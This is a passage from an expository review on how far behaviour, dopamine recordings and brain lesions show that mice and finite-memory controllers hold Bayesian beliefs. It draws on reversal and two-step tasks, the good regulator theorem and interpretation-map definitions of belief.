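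The researchers also compared licking with the expected rewards from models fitted to the dopamine data. Both kinds of model predicted licking, but the belief model was somewhat better (p = 0.032). Licking did not affect the delivery of the sugar water, so the result concerns what the mice expected and not how they chose between actions.

#### Whether two categories are enough

The results are evidence against the mouse having a single expected reward, but the two-way switch also predicts errors that rise, fall and rise again. The switch is a finite-state controller that stores only "small" or "big", and none of the six models was of this kind. Its predictions differ from the belief model's mainly at 6 µL, where the switch's error is −4 instead of −1.8. Averaging over trials could hide even this difference. If the mouse perceives the first reward with some noise, the switch will sometimes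 classify 6 µL as "small", and its average expectation will change smoothly with the reward, as a belief does. Separating the two would require checking on single trials whether expectations after 6 µL cluster near 1 and 10 µL or fall in between.

A later study, *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning*, used a task in which mice chose between two options and the hidden state switched at random. Of the many models compared, those that updated beliefs by Bayes' rule fit the mice's choices better, and they also matched dopamine release better than the non-Bayesian models did. These choices are more direct evidence about control than licking is, because they affected the rewards. But learned systems can produce similar dopamine results without an explicit Bayesian calculation. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement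 learning* used a related task, in which a smell predicts a reward that sometimes does not arrive, partly to check that its recurrent networks could reproduce earlier dopamine findings.

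## Behaviour after a surprising observation

An observation is surprising if the controller's belief gave it a low probability. Researchers often measure surprise as −log₂ P(o), which is 1 bit when the probability is 0.5 and 3.3 bits when it is 0.1. A reactive policy responds to an observation in the same way however unlikely it was, whereas a belief-based controller might ignore the same surprising observation on one occasion and change its whole course of action on another, depending on what it believed beforehand.

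### Surprise and belief change

A very surprising observation can leave a belief unchanged. In *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022) compare 18 definitions of surprise and distinguish those that measure a mismatch with a prediction from those that measure how much the belief changes.

A task described in *Neural signals encoding shifts in beliefs* separates surprise from belief change. On each trial, a person sees a shape and hears a tone, each of which predicts a win or a loss. Only one cue matters at a time, and its prediction is right on 90% of trials. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the shape matters. If both cues predict a win and the person loses, the loss had a probability of 0.1 whichever cue matters, so the belief stays at 0.9. If the shape predicts a win and the tone predicts a loss, a loss has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.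 This loss is less surprising, but it lowers the belief to 0.5. *Novelty or Surprise?* credits Itti and Baldi with the general point that data that are improbable under every model an observer considers can't help the observer choose between the models.

When the world can change abruptly, the observer also has to decide how much of the old belief to keep. Modirshanechi and colleagues show that exact Bayesian updating then mixes two beliefs. One adds the new observation to all the earlier evidence, and the other starts again from the prior and uses only the new observation. The weight on starting again is

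γ = mS / (1 + mS), where m = c / (1 − c)

Here c is the probability of a change, and S is the probability of the observation if the world has just changed, divided by its probability if it hasn't. With c = 0.04 and S = 10, γ is about 0.29.

Nassar, Bruckner and Frank (2019), in *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning*, asked people to place a shield on a circle to block shots from a hidden cannon. In one condition, the cannon kept its aim for a while and then turned to a random new direction, so a shot far from the shield probably meant that the cannon had moved. In the other, the aim drifted slowly and an occasional stray shot landed anywhere. Surprising shots made people learn more in the first condition and less in the second. A brain response called the P300 grew after surprising shots in both conditions, but a larger response predicted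 more learning in the first and less in the second, so a neural response to surprise does not by itself measure how much a person's beliefs changed.

### A reversal task

In a typical reversal task, a mouse chooses between left and right on every trial. One side gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and after each trial there is a 2% chance that the sides swap. (A real experiment used these numbers, and *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models* fits finite-state controllers to its data.)

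Let b be the probability that the side the mouse is using is the better one. A reward changes b to 0.8b / [0.8b + 0.2(1 − b)], and a failure changes it to 0.2b / [0.2b + 0.8(1 − b)]. The mouse then replaces the result, b′, with 0.98b′ + 0.02(1 − b′) to allow for a swap before the next trial.

During a long run of rewards, b levels off at about 0.97 because the possibility of a swap lowers it as much as each further reward raises it. The table shows what happens when failures follow.

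| Failures in a row | Probability of this failure beforehand | Belief afterwards | Fall in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.97 | – |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The first failure is the most surprising but changes the mouse's belief the least. The third failure makes the mouse leave, although failures are hardly surprising by then.

A belief-based mouse should discount a single failure when its belief is firm, switch abruptly after several failures, and revalue the side it hasn't tried. The chance of a reward on the untried side is 0.8 − 0.6b, which rises from 0.22 to 0.60 over the three failures, although the mouse has learned nothing directly about that side.

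Fewer failures should be needed to overturn a weaker belief. If the mouse starts from even odds, a single reward raises b to 0.79, and one failure then lowers it to 0.48. From the same start, the mouse should leave after two failures if it has had two rewards, and after three if it has had three or more. The first few rewards add up because each is only evidence, whereas in the foraging task one reward proved that the port was active, so the number of rewards should not have mattered.

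### Simpler controllers for the reversal task

Win-stay lose-shift repeats a choice after a reward and switches after a failure, so it requires memory of only the last trial. In this task it picks the better side 79% of the time and earns a reward on 67% of trials. It does not show the first part of the signature, because it switches after every failure, no matter how many rewards came before.

The failure counter from the foraging task, set to leave after three failures in a row, earns a reward on 74% of trials. It stays after a single failure and switches abruptly after the third, so it can look like belief-based control. The two differ after a single reward from an even start, when the counter still waits for three failures but the belief-based mouse leaves after one.

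Incremental value learning is harder to distinguish from belief-based control. It works like the value-accumulating model of the foraging task, but keeps a separate value for each side. After each choice, it moves the chosen side's value a fraction α of the way towards 1 for a reward or 0 for a failure. Suppose both values start at 0.5 and α = 0.25. This learner leaves after one failure if it has had one reward, after two failures if it has had two rewards, and after three failures if it has had six or more. Run length is a poor test here because the belief-based mouse also tolerates more failures after a longer run of rewards.

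The abruptness of switching looks like a more promising signature. After a long run of rewards, three failures lower the learner's value from 1 to 0.75, 0.56 and 0.42, so each failure changes the value less than the one before, whereas each failure changes the belief more. But an experimenter can observe only choices, not values. In models of choice, the probability of leaving is usually 1/(1 + exp(βd)), where d is the value of the current side minus the value of the other, and β sets how consistently the animal picks the better one. The table gives this probability after a long run of rewards.

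| Failures in a row | Belief-based, β = 10 | Value learner, β = 10 | Value learner, β = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 8% | below 1% |
| 2 | 14% | 35% | 13% |
| 3 | 89% | 69% | 91% |

The value learner switches more gradually than the belief-based mouse when both have the same β, but if the value learner's β is larger, the two are almost indistinguishable. Since β is unknown and has to be estimated from the same choices, an abrupt switch is not strong evidence of belief unless other trials constrain β.

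Habit could also explain why an animal repeats a choice after it fails. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* reports that choices in a similar 80/20 task came largely from perseveration, the tendency to repeat a choice. An animal with this tendency will do so after a failure whether or not its belief is firm.

The simple value learner can't revalue the untried side, because it updates only the side it chose. A small addition called counterfactual updating lets it also update the other side after each outcome, as if that side would have given the opposite result. This learner raises the value of the right side whenever the left side fails, even though it still doesn't represent the reward probabilities or the chance of a swap.

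### The two-step task

The two-step task applies a similar test to a longer chain of events. In the original version, action A leads to state a on 70% of trials and to state b on the rest, and action B does the reverse. Each state offers two further actions, whose reward probabilities drift between 0.25 and 0.75.

The informative event is a rare transition followed by a reward. Suppose a subject chooses A, makes the rare transition to b, and gets a reward. A model-free learner that credits the reward to the action will choose A more. A subject that knows where the actions usually lead will choose B more, because B is more likely to lead back to b. Researchers therefore look for an interaction in which rewards make subjects more likely to repeat their choice after common transitions and less likely to repeat it after rare ones. The table shows how three of the agents simulated in *Simple Plans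 or Sophisticated Habits* respond.

| Event after choosing A | Model-free | Model-based | Reward-as-cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition to a, reward | A more likely | A more likely | A |
| Common transition to a, no reward | A less likely | A less likely | B |
| Rare transition to b, reward | A more likely | A less likely | B |
| Rare transition to b, no reward | A less likely | A more likely | A |

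The model-based agent learns the values of a and b and uses the transition probabilities to work out which action is better. This gave it no advantage on the original task, where it succeeded on 55.7% of trials with its settings tuned for reward, compared with 55.8% for the model-free agent. Akam and colleagues warn that animals may give up a demanding strategy that brings so little benefit.

They therefore also simulated a reduced task with common transitions on 80% of trials, one action in each state, and reward probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 that swapped every 50 trials. The model-based agent earned a reward on 64.9% of trials and the model-free agent on 59.4%. But the larger contrast between reward probabilities also made the model-free agent show the interaction, although it ignores transitions. This agent tends to pick the better action when it already prefers that action strongly, and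 the better action more often produces a common transition with a reward or a rare transition without one. The agent was therefore already likely to repeat its choice on the trials that seem to encourage repetition. Like the drifting criterion in Gupta and Brody's simulation, this is an effect of the agent's condition before the trial. Adding a term to the analysis for whether the choice was correct removed the false interaction, but it also shrank the model-based agent's genuine one by about a third.

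#### Reward as a cue

This correction doesn't help with the reward-as-cue agent. The agent stores only where the last trial ended and whether it was rewarded, and it uses ordinary model-free learning to choose an action in each of the four cases. It learns to apply win-stay lose-shift to the second-step states, which produces a strong interaction. In the reduced task it should earn a reward on about 60% of trials, and in the simulations it did better than the standard model-free agents, so an animal with enough training has a reason to adopt this strategy.

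The influence of earlier trials distinguishes the reward-as-cue agent from the model-based agent. Events from several trials ago still influence the model-based agent, with gradually declining weight, but only the last trial influences the reward-as-cue agent.

A fourth agent, the latent-state agent, also passes that test. It uses Bayes' rule to track which of the two states currently has the higher chance of reward, then follows a fixed rule of choosing A when that state is probably a. It earned about as much as the model-based agent, and its choices looked very similar. Of the two, only the latent-state agent computes a belief about a hidden state, whereas the model-based agent learns the values of a and b separately, so a reward in a doesn't change its estimate of b. The classic interaction was designed to detect planning, and a subject can plan without such a belief or hold one without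 planning. When Akam and colleagues fitted each model to 100,000 simulated trials, they could tell the two agents apart, but they expect this to be harder with real animals, which complete fewer trials and may mix strategies.

#### Three remedies

Limiting training, one of the remedies from Akam and colleagues, should help because a subject needs to see many reversals to discover that the location of a reward predicts the best next action. People in the original task do only about 200 trials, and the experimenters explain its structure to them. But short experiments produce too little data for detailed analysis.

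Another remedy, discussed below, is to record neural activity. The last is to reverse the transitions from time to time, so that A leads mostly to state b. A reward in state a then no longer means that A is the right choice, and the reward-as-cue agent's fixed rule fails. A model-based agent that keeps learning the transitions can adjust, and so can a belief-based controller whose hidden state includes both the current transitions and which state is better. Reversals can therefore detect a fixed rule but can't rule out belief-based control.

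### What mice choose

Le, Yildirim and colleagues (2023), in *Mixtures of strategies underlie rodent behavior during reversal learning*, gave 21 mice a simple reversal task in which turning a wheel in one direction always brought a reward and turning it in the other never did. The rewarded direction switched after at least 15 to 25 trials. The optimal strategy, win-stay lose-shift, would be right at least 93% of the time, but after 30 days the mice averaged 62%. They were slow to switch and often went back to the unrewarded direction afterwards.

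Session averages hide much of this behaviour. In 20 of the 21 mice, performance varied more from block to block than a single strategy would allow. Le and colleagues therefore fitted a model in which a mouse moves between several modes, each with its own delay before switching, sharpness of switching and rate of later errors. They matched these modes to simulated agents that either learn values or infer the hidden state. The share of blocks in modes resembling inference rose from about 9% in the first five days to 22% on day 30, and the other blocks still resembled value learning.

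These conclusions rest entirely on the mice's choices, which are stronger evidence that mice mix strategies than that one of those strategies is inference. The label "inference" was given to modes in which mice switched sides quickly and made few errors afterwards. In a task without chance, however, a single failure proves that the sides have swapped, so a mouse that uses win-stay lose-shift behaves the same way as a belief-based one.

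A task with chance outcomes is more informative. In *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus*, Mishchanchuk, Gregoriou and colleagues (2024) gave mice two levers that delivered reward with probabilities 0.7 and 0.1, which swapped after 10 to 32 choices of the better lever. The mice chose the newly better lever more often than chance about four trials after a swap. Models that infer the hidden state described their choices better than value-learning models did, including those with counterfactual updating, forgetting and changing learning rates.

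However, the fitted models don't show the expected response to failures. A failure is three times as likely on the worse lever as on the better one (0.9 against 0.3), so a few in a row should be strong evidence that the mouse is on the worse lever. In most of the fits, though, the parameter for learning from failures was close to zero. If it is exactly zero, the model still infers the hidden state from rewards, but during a run of failures its belief only drifts back towards 0.5, never past it, and it changes levers only through randomness or bias in its choices.

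*Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* (Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton, 2024) reports that 18 mice were insensitive to failures in a two-step task. Rewards, as expected, encouraged the mice to repeat their choice after common transitions and switch after rare ones. After a trial without a reward, they were about equally likely to repeat their choice whichever transition had occurred. Neither the standard model-based agent nor the latent-state agent behaved like this. When the researchers changed both models to learn less from failures, both matched the mice closely, and the researchers could not tell which was better even with data from more than 180,000 trials.

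The choices in *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* were also evidence mainly against simple value learners, because complex reinforcement-learning models did better than simple ones too.

### Recording and changing brain activity

Blanco-Pozo and colleagues could not separate the models by the mice's choices, but the models make different predictions about value. If a mouse believes that only one port is good at a time, a reward at the upper port should lower its estimate of the lower port. A model-based learner that keeps a separate value for each port would not change the lower port's value. Dopamine activity reflects these values when the mouse finds out which port is available. The dopamine response to the lower port was weaker if the previous trial had ended with a reward at the upper port. This is direct evidence that the mice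 revalued an option they had not just tried.

Mishchanchuk and colleagues found the same kind of effect with levers. Suppose a mouse begins with even beliefs, presses the left lever once, then presses the right lever and gets a reward. The chance of a reward on the right was about 0.18 if the left press had been rewarded and about 0.55 if it had not. A mouse that infers the hidden state should therefore be more surprised in the first case, while a simple value learner should be equally surprised in both. Dopamine matched the inference model's prediction.

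Both findings come from recordings, so they show what dopamine activity correlates with but not what causes the choices. They also don't rule out counterfactual updating, which lowers the value of one option when the other is rewarded.

Mishchanchuk and colleagues trained mice and then destroyed neurons on both sides of the brain in the ventral hippocampus, a region better known for memory and emotion. The mice performed worse, and their choices looked less like inference and more like value learning. Damage on one side left behaviour unchanged, but dopamine on that side no longer reflected the outcome at the other lever. The region is therefore necessary for the behaviour that looks like inference, at least in this task. As with the orbitofrontal cortex in the foraging task, this doesn't show whether the region computes a probability.

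Blanco-Pozo and colleagues used light to activate dopamine neurons in seven mice. Activation just after the first choice made the mice more likely to repeat that choice on the next trial. Neither activating nor silencing the neurons at the moment of the outcome, when a reward normally produces a large burst, had a detectable effect on the next choice. The absence of an effect is informative because the same light was strong enough to make mice poke their noses into a port to receive it, and a Bayesian comparison favoured "no effect" over "acts like a reward" by about 20 to 1.

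Rewards clearly influenced the next choice, so they must have acted through something other than the burst of dopamine. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues propose that rewards matter because they provide information about which port is good. The result is evidence against the idea that dopamine adjusts the values behind each choice from trial to trial, but it doesn't rule out a value learner that uses some other signal.

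The researchers built a model from two neural networks to show that their proposal could work. A recurrent network learned to predict the next observation, and a second network learned from rewards which actions to take, given the first network's activity. The researchers did not program Bayes' rule into either network. After training, they froze all the connections, so only the recurrent activity could carry information from one trial to the next. The activity tracked which port was good, the simulated choices followed it, and simulated dopamine affected the next choice at the same moment as in the mice.

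## Why every finite-memory controller can be read as having beliefs

Whether a recurrent network like the one Blanco-Pozo and colleagues trained has beliefs depends on how strictly we define "belief". Under the loosest formal definitions, an observer can assign beliefs to every controller with finite memory. The five-state counter for the tiger problem is a small example.

### Beliefs for the five-state counter

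The table assigns each of the counter's states a probability that the tiger is on the left.

| Internal state | Action | Probability of "left" | Next state after a sound from the left | Next state after a sound from the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left leads by two | Opens the right door | 0.97 | Level | Level |
| Left leads by one | Listens | 0.85 | Left leads by two | Level |
| Level | Listens | 0.50 | Left leads by one | Right leads by one |
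| Right leads by one | Listens | 0.15 | Level | Right leads by two |
| Right leads by two | Opens the left door | 0.03 | Level | Level |

The ten moves, two from each state, are easy to check against Bayes' rule using odds. The odds of "left" are 1 in the level state, 17/3 (about 5.7) when the left leads by one, and (17/3)², about 32, when it leads by two. When the right leads, the odds are the reciprocals of these numbers. Each of the six moves from the three listening states multiplies or divides the odds by 17/3, as Bayes' rule requires after a sound. The other four moves return the odds to 1, as they should, because they follow the opening of a door, which resets the problem.

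Kaelbling and colleagues remark that the counter's current state is a sufficient representation of the current belief. The counter also acts exactly like the optimal belief-based controller, so any argument that it lacks beliefs must rest on something other than its actions in the standard problem.

The same assignment fails for the two-in-a-row controller, which opens a door whenever two successive sounds agree. The simplest version has one internal state for "the last sound came from the left". It reaches that state both after a single left, when the belief should be 0.85, and after a right followed by a left, when the belief should be 0.5, so the state can't represent both beliefs. A larger version could use separate states for these cases, but it would still open a door too early after a right followed by two lefts.

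### Two conditions

Biehl and Virgo turn these two kinds of failure into a definition. They consider machines whose current internal state determines the action and whose next internal state depends, possibly at random, on the observation. To interpret such a machine as solving a POMDP, an observer chooses the POMDP and an interpretation map ψ, which assigns a belief ψ(m) to each internal state m. The choice must meet two conditions:

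1. **Consistent updating.** If the machine moves from m to m′ after an observation, ψ(m′) must be the belief that Bayes' rule gives, starting from ψ(m) and using the machine's action and the observation. Observations that have zero probability under the interpretation impose no condition.
2. **Optimal action.** The action in state m must be the optimal one for the belief ψ(m).

The counter meets both conditions. The machine doesn't need to receive the POMDP's rewards, and the hidden states don't need to exist outside the observer's description. But the updating must be exact, so the definition excludes systems that only approximate Bayes' rule.

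Biehl and Virgo's own example is closer to a belief-based controller. Its internal state is a number from 0 to 1, which the interpretation map treats as the probability of the first of two hidden states. The machine takes action 2 when the number is at least 0.1188 and action 1 otherwise. If the number is 0.5 and the first of two possible observations arrives, the machine changes the number to 0.648. Bayes' rule gives the same result. The predicted probabilities of the two hidden states are 0.45 and 0.55, and the observation has probability 0.9 in the first state and 0.4 in the second, so the updated probability of the first state is 0.405/(0.405 + 0.22) = 0.648. The definition doesn't distinguish this machine from the counter, whose states stand for probabilities but aren't probabilities themselves.

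### Consistent beliefs can be wrong

Whether an interpretation is consistent depends only on the machine and the observer's chosen POMDP, not on the real environment, so the beliefs may be false.

For example, an observer could interpret the counter as assuming that sounds are 90% reliable instead of 85%. The beliefs for leads of one and two then become 0.90 and 0.99, every move still obeys Bayes' rule, and the actions are still optimal. At 90% reliability and a discount factor of 0.95, waiting for a lead of two returns 33.1, compared with −20 for opening a door after one sound and 22.0 for waiting for a lead of three. If sounds are actually 85% reliable, the counter is therefore either right about its sensor or overconfident, depending on the interpretation, and nothing inside the counter is evidence for one interpretation over the other.

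The assigned beliefs can also be unrelated to the world. If coin flips replaced the sounds, the counter's states would carry no information about the tiger, but its assigned beliefs would still update consistently.

### An interpretation for any machine

The observer chooses the POMDP, so the observer can choose one in which the hidden state has only one possible value and every action always brings the same reward. The observer then assigns probability 1 to that value for every internal state of the machine. No observation can change this probability, so the updating is consistent. Every action is equally good, so whatever the machine does is optimal. This works for any machine, including one that moves between its states at random.

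Biehl and Virgo write the optimal action as a function of the belief, and this construction has only one belief. If the machine acts differently in different internal states, the construction therefore works only if any action tied for best counts as optimal.

Another construction avoids ties, at least for machines that don't change state at random. The observer invents a world with one hidden state for each internal state of the machine. All observations are equally likely, and each one changes the hidden state exactly as it changes the machine's internal state. The reward is 1 for the action that the machine takes in the matching internal state and 0 for any other. The interpretation map assigns certainty to the matching hidden state, so when the machine is in its third state, it "believes" that the world is in its third state. This belief matches what Bayes' rule gives after every observation,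 and the machine's action is the only optimal one.

Even the two-in-a-row controller has beliefs of this kind, although they are not about a tiger. They change with the observations and match every action, so requiring beliefs to do both would not exclude them. We learn nothing from them because the observer made the world they are about by copying the controller.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, reach a similar result from behaviour alone. In their framework, an environment may give a success signal at each step, and an optimal policy maximises the chance of at least one success. For any deterministic policy, they construct an environment that gives success with probability 3/4 at each step as long as the agent acts as that policy would, and never again after any other action. The policy is certain to succeed eventually, whereas any policy that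 acts differently has some chance of failing. Every deterministic policy is therefore the only optimal policy for some goal. McGregor and colleagues conclude that optimal systems have no special detectable feature other than determinism.

They also show that an observer can update the beliefs attributed to an optimal policy by a form of Bayes' rule. This can fail if the policy is optimal only among policies with a given amount of memory. In their example, a controller with n memory states has to begin with a special action and then copy each observation it receives. There are n kinds of observation, but the controller needs one memory state for the special action, so it can't copy them all. After the first step, a different policy with n memory states would do better. An observer who interpreted the controller as making the best use of its memory at the start therefore can't maintain that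 interpretation by updating the attributed beliefs.

The claim that every finite-memory controller can be read as having beliefs is therefore true, but it is uninformative unless we restrict the observer's choices. One obvious restriction is that the beliefs must be about the controller's real environment.

### A theorem about real environments

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that every system that performs a regulation task can be interpreted as having beliefs about its environment. Here a belief is a set of possible states, without probabilities.

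The agent has internal states x. In state x it takes the action r(x), and after a sensor reading s it moves to the state u(x, s). The environment has states y. In state y, an action a produces a new state y′ and a reading s, given by (y′, s) = e(y, a). Nothing is random, so each pair (x, y) leads to exactly one next pair, (u(x, s), y′).

A thermostat with one bit of memory is an example. The room warms by 1 degree per step when the heater is on and cools by 1 degree per step when it is off. The sensor reads "cold" at 19 degrees or below, "fine" at 20, and "warm" at 21 or above. The thermostat switches the heater on after "cold", switches it off after "warm", and leaves it unchanged after "fine".

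#### From regulation to beliefs

The observer first chooses a good set G, which contains every pair (x, y) that counts as success. For the thermostat, let G contain all pairs with a temperature from 19 to 21.

The next step is to find a regulating set R, which is a non-empty subset of G that is forward-closed, meaning a system that starts in R stays in R. The thermostat has one with four pairs, which form a cycle: (on, 19), (on, 20), (off, 21), (off, 20), and back to (on, 19). Virgo and colleagues call an agent a good regulator if it has a regulating set.

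The belief map then comes directly from R:

ψ(x) = all y such that (x, y) is in R

When the heater is on, ψ gives "19 or 20", and when it is off, ψ gives "20 or 21".

To check whether these beliefs update properly, imagine a person who knows only that the environment is in some set B. The person takes action a and receives the reading s. The states that remain possible are

update(B, a, s) = all y′ such that e(y, a) = (y′, s) for some y in B

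The map ψ is consistent if, for every x and s, the set update(ψ(x), r(x), s) lies inside ψ(u(x, s)). The new belief, ψ(u(x, s)), may be larger than the updated set because Virgo and colleagues allow the agent to forget. The table shows that the thermostat needs this allowance.

| Heater | Belief before | Reading | Temperatures still possible | Heater afterwards | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
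| On | 19 or 20 | Fine | 20 | On | 19 or 20 |
| On | 19 or 20 | Warm | 21 | Off | 20 or 21 |
| Off | 20 or 21 | Fine | 20 | Off | 20 or 21 |
| Off | 20 or 21 | Cold | 19 | On | 19 or 20 |

#### The proof

The central step is to show that R is forward-closed exactly when ψ is consistent.

Suppose R is forward-closed, and take any y′ in update(ψ(x), r(x), s). By the definition of the update, some y in ψ(x) satisfies e(y, r(x)) = (y′, s). Since y is in ψ(x), the pair (x, y) is in R. The next pair, (u(x, s), y′), is also in R because R is forward-closed. So y′ is in ψ(u(x, s)), and ψ is consistent.

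Now suppose ψ is consistent, and take any pair (x, y) in R. Let (y′, s) = e(y, r(x)). Since y is in ψ(x), the new state y′ is in update(ψ(x), r(x), s), so it is also in ψ(u(x, s)) by consistency. The next pair, (u(x, s), y′), is therefore in R, so R is forward-closed.

The rest of the proof adds the goal. Let φ(x) be the set of environment states in which the agent's goal is met when its internal state is x, that is, all y such that (x, y) is in G. R lies inside G exactly when ψ(x) lies inside φ(x) for every x, and R is non-empty exactly when at least one ψ(x) is non-empty. An agent is therefore a good regulator exactly when an observer can assign it beliefs about its environment that update consistently, allow at least one possibility in some internal state, and always imply that its goal is met.

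#### Limits

The theorem covers only deterministic systems that move in discrete steps, and Virgo and colleagues say it is not obvious how to extend it to random ones. It also uses sets instead of probabilities, which removes the gradations that matter in the tiger problem. No number of sounds rules out either door, so the counter's beliefs of 0.5, 0.85 and 0.97 all become the same set, "left or right".

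The definition of a good regulator is also weak, because the agent only has to succeed from one starting pair. A broken thermostat that never switches the heater on is a good regulator of a room that happens to stay at 20 degrees. If the good set contains every pair, R can contain every pair too, and any agent then believes that anything is possible. Limiting the beliefs to the real environment therefore excludes invented worlds but still allows beliefs without content.

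### The earlier good regulator theorem

The 2025 paper's title refers to a well-known claim in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). Their theorem is narrower than their title, since it says only that a regulator that is "maximally both successful and simple" must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning roughly that its structure matches the system's. Conant and Ashby nevertheless drew the corollary that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to regulate successfully and efficiently for survival.

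Virgo and colleagues point out that Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem leaves out successful regulators that are more complex than necessary, so it doesn't show that every good regulator is a model. They prove a theorem that covers all good regulators, but they use "model" in a different sense. Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model because it behaves like a simplified version of the system, whereas Virgo and colleagues say it has a model because an observer can assign it beliefs that update in line with the system's behaviour.

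According to Virgo and colleagues, Conant and Ashby inferred that engineers have no reason to design a regulator without first building a model. The newer theorem does not imply this, because it also applies to regulators that nobody would design by building a model first.

### The doorstop and the alternating policy

The clearest example is a doorstop. It has one internal state, no sensors and one "action", staying where it is. If the good set is "the door is open" and the door stays open, the doorstop is a good regulator, and the theorem assigns it the belief that the door is in the set R. This belief never changes, and it remains consistent because a door in R stays in R. R might be very complicated if the building is draughty and the door is heavy, but none of that complexity depends on the doorstop's state. Virgo and colleagues accept this interpretation as valid but say it isn't necessarily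 a good idea to take it seriously.

At the other extreme, they describe a detective who searches for clues, questions witnesses and eliminates suspects. The theorem would assign the detective a set of suspects that shrinks as evidence comes in, which is close to what we ordinarily mean by the detective's beliefs.

The alternating policy from the two-state world is an intermediate case. It has two internal states, "A next" and "B next". Let the good set contain the pairs in which the next action will change the world's state: "A next" with the world in b, and "B next" with the world in a. Each pair leads to the other, so they form a regulating set. The belief map assigns "A next" certainty that the world is in b, and "B next" certainty that it is in a.

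The beliefs assigned to the policy are certain even though it uses no observations, because each action puts the system in a known state. If the first assigned belief is wrong, the belief after the first action is still correct.

The policy also meets Biehl and Virgo's conditions, even if the world has a sensor that is right 60% of the time. Once action A has put the world in state a, Bayes' rule assigns that state probability 1 whatever the sensor reads. A belief-based controller that knew the effects of its actions would also ignore the sensor, except perhaps when choosing its first action. So ignoring observations doesn't prove that a controller has no beliefs.

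However, the content of these beliefs comes from the world. Suppose an engineer swaps the effects of the two actions, so that A leads to b and B leads to a. Alternation still changes the state every time and works just as well. But the theorem now assigns the belief "a" before action A and "b" before action B, the reverse of the original beliefs, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

### A lookup table over histories

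Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, raises a different problem with attributing mental states to a system based on its behaviour. He defines psychologism as the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation even though only one of them is intelligent. His example is a machine that would sound like a person but only looks up its replies. It stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour, finds one that begins with the exchange so far, and gives the next line.

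Suppose an engineer builds a table for the tiger problem that lists every sequence of up to 20 sounds, including the empty one, with the optimal action beside each. The table has 2,097,151 entries. For 20 steps, it acts exactly like the counter and the optimal belief-based controller.

The table also passes the formal tests over those steps. Its internal state is its current entry, and an observer can assign each entry the belief that Bayes' rule gives for that sequence of sounds. Under this assignment, every move between entries is consistent and every action is optimal. More than two million entries map to only five beliefs, but Biehl and Virgo's definition allows several internal states to stand for the same belief.

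### What having a belief could mean

For Virgo and colleagues, beliefs are part of an observer's description, so they depend on the observer as much as on the system, and another observer may describe the same system differently. On this view, we may describe the doorstop as having beliefs, but we have no reason to, because the description is useless. The lookup table is no problem either, because describing it in terms of beliefs predicts its actions just as well as it does for the counter. However, the question of whether the counter really has beliefs, beyond the descriptions that fit it, then has no answer, which is a serious drawback for an experimenter who wants to know how an animal chooses.

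The philosopher Daniel Dennett ties such descriptions more closely to evidence. As Biehl and Virgo summarise his proposal, we should treat a system as an agent with beliefs and desires if doing so predicts its behaviour better than a description of its physical parts does. Virgo and colleagues, citing Dennett, add that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system. The doorstop doesn't qualify as an agent by this test, because physics already predicts that it will stay put. The table is harder to dismiss, because its actions follow a real pattern and "it listens until it is sure enough, then opens the safer door" replaces more than two million entries. The best reply on this view is probably that the table has whatever beliefs the pattern supports, and that we are reluctant to say so because no table of realistic size could cover a richer task. This reply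 is reasonable, but it doesn't help with the counter, because "it counts to a lead of two" is just as short and predicts just as well. Within the standard problem, then, the pattern gives no reason to prefer beliefs to counting.

On a third view, a system has beliefs only if evidence changes its internal state and that state brings about its actions. The doorstop fails because it has no state that varies. The alternating policy has one, but observations don't affect it, so the policy qualifies only if its memory of an action can count as evidence of that action's effect.

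The lookup table has a state that responds to evidence and determines action, but it has no single state for "the tiger is probably on the left". The sequences "left" and "left, right, left" both give a belief of 0.85, but they have separate entries, so changing the action for one doesn't change it for the other. In the counter, both sequences lead to the same internal state, so changing the action for that state affects both. The table and the counter can therefore differ under the third view even though they behave identically, which makes this view the most useful of the three for separating belief-based controllers from mimics. It also explains why researchers silence brain regions instead of only watching what animals choose.

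The counter remains a difficult case, because its lead plays much of the causal role that this view requires of a belief. To exclude it, we have to add a requirement, such as that the system represents the reliability of its evidence separately. Suppose a belief-based controller stores the number 0.85 as the reliability of listening and opens a door when its belief passes 0.95. If an engineer changes the stored number to 0.65, the controller will wait for a lead of five, because a lead of four now gives a belief of only 0.92. Five is also the optimal lead at this reliability. The counter doesn't store a reliability, so to make it wait for a lead of five, the engineer would have to rebuild it with eleven internal states instead of five.

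## What behaviour can still establish about memory and models

An observer who is free to choose the environment can interpret any finite-memory controller as having beliefs, so such an interpretation is no evidence about how the controller works. Behaviour still sets a lower limit on the memory a system needs. If the system pursues many different goals, its choices can also show how well it is adapted to the way its real environment works.

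### The least memory that fits the behaviour

Unless a controller changes state at random, it will respond in the same way to the same future observations whenever it starts from the same internal state. So if the controller responds differently to the same sequence of observations after two different histories, those histories must have led to different internal states. If an observer can separate every pair in a set of k histories this way, the controller has at least k internal states.

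The table applies this to the optimal tiger controller.

| Sounds since the reset | Action now | Action after one more sound from the left | Action after one more sound from the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Listens | Listens | Listens |
| Left | Listens | Opens the right door | Listens |
| Right | Listens | Listens | Opens the left door |
| Left, left | Opens the right door | – | – |
| Right, right | Opens the left door | – | – |

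No two rows are the same, so any controller that behaves like this and doesn't change state at random needs at least five internal states. The five-state counter shows that five are enough. The next action alone would separate the rows into only three groups, because the controller listens in each of the first three.

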